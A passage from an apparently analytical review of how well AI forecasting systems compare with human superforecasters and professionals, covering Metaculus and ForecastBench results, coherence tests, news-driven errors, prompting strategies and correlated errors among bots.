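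In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that those superforecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated, although they normally rely heavily on discussion and updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is sound. It also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the model was shown.

A forecaster can score very well by copying an accurate market price, without any independent judgement. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) analyses ForecastBench's results up to 11 August and reports that 442 forecasters scored worse than the market price they were given. None clearly beat it after allowing for the number of entrants (527), though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Parity between these two on these questions may therefore mean that both are about as good as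 the market.

Metaculus hides its professional forecasters' answers from the AI systems, or bots, that compete with them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how a team of the ten best bots did against a team of ten professionals. Zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals were ahead:

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
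| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time, but that doesn't prove they are equal. For the 99 shared questions in the spring, Metaculus calculated a 95% confidence interval from the bots being 4.87 points worse to 2.37 points better. In the summer, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

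Preseen's AI system came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to anyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the unfinished summer cup, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, but had written a year earlier that such systems could not compete with the best people. A simpler system, a Metaculus bot that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a news service, ranked only 33rd in the spring cup among the 54 entrants who had answered most of the questions.

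### Conditional questions and questions about AI

Most of these tests use questions about whether something will happen. A policymaker is more likely to ask what will happen *if* a government requires licences for AI models. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions, and they did significantly worse on them. Researchers there expected gradual improvement but would not guess how good the systems had become. A new test was under way in November.

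Even a correct conditional forecast may not answer the causal question behind it. Suppose AI companies are likely to delay their models in years when Congress passes a licensing law. The law might cause the delays, or a serious accident might cause both the law and the delays. An AI system can make separate forecasts for many more combinations of circumstances than a person could, which might distinguish these explanations, but Alexander knows of no study of how well this works.

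The institute is trying to study it with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they can't do with real decisions in Congress. The experiments should show whether a system can tell causes from coincidences in the game, though success there might not carry over to politics.

Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI development every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. Language models may be at a particular disadvantage in forecasting AI because their knowledge of the industry ends with their training data. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a test in which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as the training data aged. Searching the news reduced the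 loss but did not eliminate it.

The tournaments include questions about AI companies but don't report accuracy on them separately. Metaculus included AI as a category in spring 2026, with questions such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Its analysis combines these with questions on all other topics, including elections and Tesla deliveries. A system could therefore do very well overall but forecast poorly what OpenAI or Anthropic will do.

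### Coherence, news and rumours

Researchers can check whether a system's probabilities are coherent without waiting for the outcomes, which is useful for forecasts about 2030. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) sets out several tests, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% and whether rewording a question changes the answer. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes a form of the conjunction rule. A system breaks this rule if it gives a new Claude model a 40% chance of release by June but only a 35% chance by September.

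Coherence is only a minimum requirement, because a system that answers 50% to every question and its opposite passes the first test. By August 2026, de Neufville thought AI systems understood that probabilities must add up to 100% but still sometimes applied probability incorrectly. If a system gives an event 70% and its opposite 50%, coherentization changes these to 60% and 40%.

News articles can make language models' forecasts worse. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) examines the answers and written reasoning of models given news articles. The articles sometimes helped, for example by clarifying what period a question covered. But models also treated speculation as fact, and some moved from a cautious and correct "no" to a confident "yes" because of the headlines, neglecting how slowly institutions act. One question was about an academic programme called MATS, but most of the articles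 were about a trucking show with the same initials, and the model answered as if the question were about the show.

More news does not necessarily help a model update its forecast. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) gave three small open models either the latest news item on a question or every item since the starting date. The full history did not consistently improve their updates. With it, two of the models became more likely to predict a change when the human forecasts used for comparison had not changed. The leading systems of 2026 may be less prone to this because they use much stronger models, and Cassi's system filters articles for relevance and recency.

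Repeated coverage also makes double counting easy. A rumour with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 should raise a 20% forecast to 27%, but a system that treats ten reports of it as ten independent pieces of evidence will reach 94%.

*The Corroboration Illusion: When More News Makes LLM Forecasts Less True* (2026) tests adding a warning to the prompt. One version tells the model that most questions of this kind resolve "no" and that news coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen. The first piece of advice could improve a model's scores just by lowering all its forecasts, without making it any better at judging news. The second is too strong, since a rumour with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 is evidence, though weak.

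### Do structured prompts help?

An early experiment had the same problem with lowered forecasts. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) prompted models to use strategies that work for people, and the models became less accurate. The strategies had raised the models' probabilities, but most of the events did not happen. The simplest model had looked good mainly because it gave low probabilities to almost everything.

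The researchers also reversed every question to expose this. If 10% of events happen, a system that always answers 10% has an average Brier score of 0.09. If it still answers 10% when asked whether each event will *fail* to happen, its score worsens to 0.73. A structured prompt can therefore seem to help or harm a model's reasoning when it has only shifted the model's usual answer.

In Metaculus' experiments, prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did significantly worse than others, though the sample was small. Having one model play several personalities brought little or no improvement. Explicit base rates look more promising. In a survey, 40% of the top 15 prizewinners in autumn 2025 said their systems calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half of winners. But the builders chose their own methods, and the better ones probably did several things differently.

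Metaculus' own bots have to describe one scenario that leads to "no" and another that leads to "yes" before giving a probability, much like the exercises in considering the opposite. They all use essentially the same prompt, so we can't tell from their scores whether the scenarios help.

*Before the Action* tests the earlier step of coming up with explanations. Its July 2026 benchmark has 988 cases built from finished documents such as accident investigations, reports on computer failures and scientific papers. The researchers removed the conclusions and had 15 models suggest hypotheses from the remaining facts. Another model then compared the answers in pairs on qualities such as how well the facts supported them and, where several hypotheses were allowed, how varied they were. The judging model's overall ranking closely matched that of human experts.

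The models also tried the task with a library of 12 structured techniques, including ACH. Kimi K2.5 gained 88 rating points, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost nearly 60, on a scale where about 360 points separated the best model from the worst. Stronger models did not consistently gain more or less than weaker ones. Some models ended up with fewer hypotheses after working through the techniques, the opposite of what Heuer intended.

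The models chose which techniques to use, so the results do not isolate the effect of ACH. The judge did not score whether a list contained the true cause, and the models did not have to give probabilities. One of the six subjects was research papers on machine learning, but none was the behaviour of AI companies.

### Do different systems make the same mistakes?

A pool of AI systems has the same weakness as a pool of people who believe one story. The weakness may be worse for AI systems because many of them use the same few models and draw on the same news. Suppose ten systems each have a standard deviation of 15 points in their errors, and any two systems' errors have a correlation of 0.6. The expected squared error of their average is 225 × (0.6 + 0.4/10), or 144. If the errors were independent, it would be 22.5 for ten systems and 112.5 for two, so the average of ten correlated systems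 is less accurate than the average of two independent ones.

The 0.6 is invented, and neither Metaculus nor the Forecasting Research Institute gives a real figure in these results. Some builders have combined models partly because they expected the models' errors to differ. The company Mantic tested a combination of four models, and the maker of one successful open-source bot added xAI's Grok.

Adding more bots has not helped much. In spring 2026, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. Independent errors should mostly cancel in such a large group, so the weaker bots may well share some mistakes. Or they might have been so erratic that they lowered the team's score without sharing any.

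Researchers could measure this by checking how closely systems' errors correlate on resolved questions. A high correlation would not be enough, because even two excellent forecasters who never exchange information will both look wrong when an unlikely event happens. Researchers would need to compare it with the correlation between human forecasters on the same questions. The human forecasters would have to work without AI, which may be hard to arrange. De Neufville reports that top forecasters already use AI for research. In an experiment with 991 people, an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24% to 28%.
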